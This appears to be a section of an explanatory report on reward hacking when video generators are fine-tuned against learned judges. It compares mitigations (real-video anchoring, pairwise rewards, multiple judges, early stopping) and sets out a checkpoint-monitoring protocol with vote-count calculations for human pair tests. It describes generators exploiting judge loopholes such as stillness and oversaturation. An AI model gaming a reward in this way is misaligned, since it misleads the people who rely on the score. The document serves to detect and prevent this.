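CoRe reached a motion score of 86.72 after 600 steps and raised VBench's total from 83.96 to 84.92. Imaging quality was 64.40, no real improvement on the 64.23 reached with a frozen judge after 1,000 updates. An appendix that covers "every run" lists only 61.2 and 61.5 for the full method, and none of its runs match the headline figures. CoRe probably keeps this small generator's videos from becoming still during training, but there is no evidence yet that people prefer them.

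**Anchoring to real video** has somewhat clearer support. In the frozen-judge experiments, adding the anchor led to a gradual decline over 1,000 updates instead of a collapse within 100. Su and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison from the same starting point. After 100 more updates, the motion score was 69.44 when the generator was trained towards a matching real video's score, and 56.94 when it was trained towards a fixed high score. But a strong anchor can limit what the generator learns. CoRe's feature comparison made the generator copy the camera and object movement of the matching real video.

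There is good evidence that switching the training objective to **pairwise rewards**, while keeping the same judge, works for images, but Wang and colleagues did not test this on video. Scoring every pair in a group of eight clips takes 28 comparisons, and each comparison takes more compute for videos than for images.

Using several judges can cancel out their individual biases, but not the biases they share. Combining HPSv2 with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it. The three outside judges favoured the damaged images, which suggests that more judges of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

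**Early stopping** takes little effort and can work well. In one of Su and colleagues' runs without safeguards, the average of six VBench scores was 83.60 at step 300, close to CoRe's 84.05, but had fallen to 73.42 by step 750. The right moment to stop is hard to recognise because the reward can keep rising after quality has started to fall.

Reports on large generators mention some of these precautions. *Seedance 1.0* combines several reward models, and *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* adds a final human comparison. Meituan's LongCat-Video uses GRPO-style training, according to Lian and colleagues. A final human comparison can keep a damaged model from being released, but a team has to test earlier checkpoints (copies of the generator saved during training) to find out when the damage began.

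### Monitoring a training run

A team can combine frequent automated checks with a few human tests:

1. **Attack the judge before training.** Freeze, sharpen, darken and saturate about fifty clips, and have people compare each edit with its original. If the judge prefers edits that people don't, training will probably find the same loophole.
2. **Set aside test prompts and save the starting model.** Every checkpoint makes clips from the same prompts, none of which appear in training.
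3. **Check motion, variety and an outside judge every 25 to 50 updates.** The team can measure variety by making four clips per prompt and calculating the average distance between them, using a network that plays no part in the reward.
4. **Hold human pair tests at three to five checkpoints.** Raters compare each checkpoint's clip with the starting model's clip for the same prompt, without knowing which is which. They vote separately on overall preference, movement, and match with the prompt.
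5. **Follow a stopping rule written before training.** Otherwise a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad result.

The outside judge should differ from the reward model in design and training data. If its score falls while the reward rises, the team has good reason to pause training. If both rise, the team still needs the human test, because both judges may give high scores to the same fault. A rise or fall in the outside judge's score means little if it is smaller than that judge's resolving power.

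Seventy-two clips are enough to detect a collapse in motion but not a modest decline. If two-thirds of the clips move, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 72 clips and 4.6 with 400. The automated checks also need to be frequent, because the fastest collapse in Su and colleagues' refitting runs took 50 updates.

### How many votes a pair test needs

If training has changed nothing, raters should prefer the new checkpoint 50% of the time. Suppose the team wants to detect a true win rate of 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the change (the test's *power*). The number of votes is approximately

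n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (win rate − 0.5)².

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk, 0.84 sets the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when both answers are equally likely. Detecting a rise to 55% or a decline to 45% requires n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784 votes.

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 65% | 87 |

At 20 seconds per vote, 784 votes take a little over four hours of rating time. A test with 100 votes has a margin of error of about ten points, so the result could be 50% even if the true rate had fallen to 41%.

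The total of 784 votes also assumes that the votes are independent. Five people who vote on the same two clips see the same faults, so their votes add less information than votes on five different pairs. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the team needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many votes, or about 1,410 votes on 282 pairs. Collecting one vote on each of 784 pairs takes fewer votes and covers more prompts, but the team should still spread the work over many raters so that no one person's taste decides the result.

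Repeated tests raise the risk of a false alarm. With five checkpoints and a 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 25%. Lowering the risk to 1% per checkpoint keeps the total at 5% or less, but then each test needs about 1,170 votes.

To find out whether a later checkpoint is worse than an earlier one, raters should compare the two directly. Suppose the earlier checkpoint beats the starting model 60% of the time and the later one beats it 55% of the time. Detecting that difference by comparing each checkpoint with the starting model takes about 1,530 votes per checkpoint. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier checkpoint would win a direct comparison about 55% of the time, and 784 votes are enough to detect that advantage.

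A stopping rule might pause training if the share of moving clips falls ten points below its starting level, if variety falls by a fifth, or if the outside judge's score declines at two checks in a row while the reward rises. Raters then compare the current checkpoint with the last one that passed a human test. If they significantly prefer the older checkpoint, the team goes back to it and changes the judge or the training method before continuing. These limits are examples, and a team should set its own based on how much its automated measures vary between repeated samples from the starting model.

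When training ends, the team will probably choose the checkpoint with the highest human win rate. Part of its lead over the other checkpoints will be luck, for the same reason that the highest-scoring of ten judges looks better than it is. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test with new prompts and new human votes.
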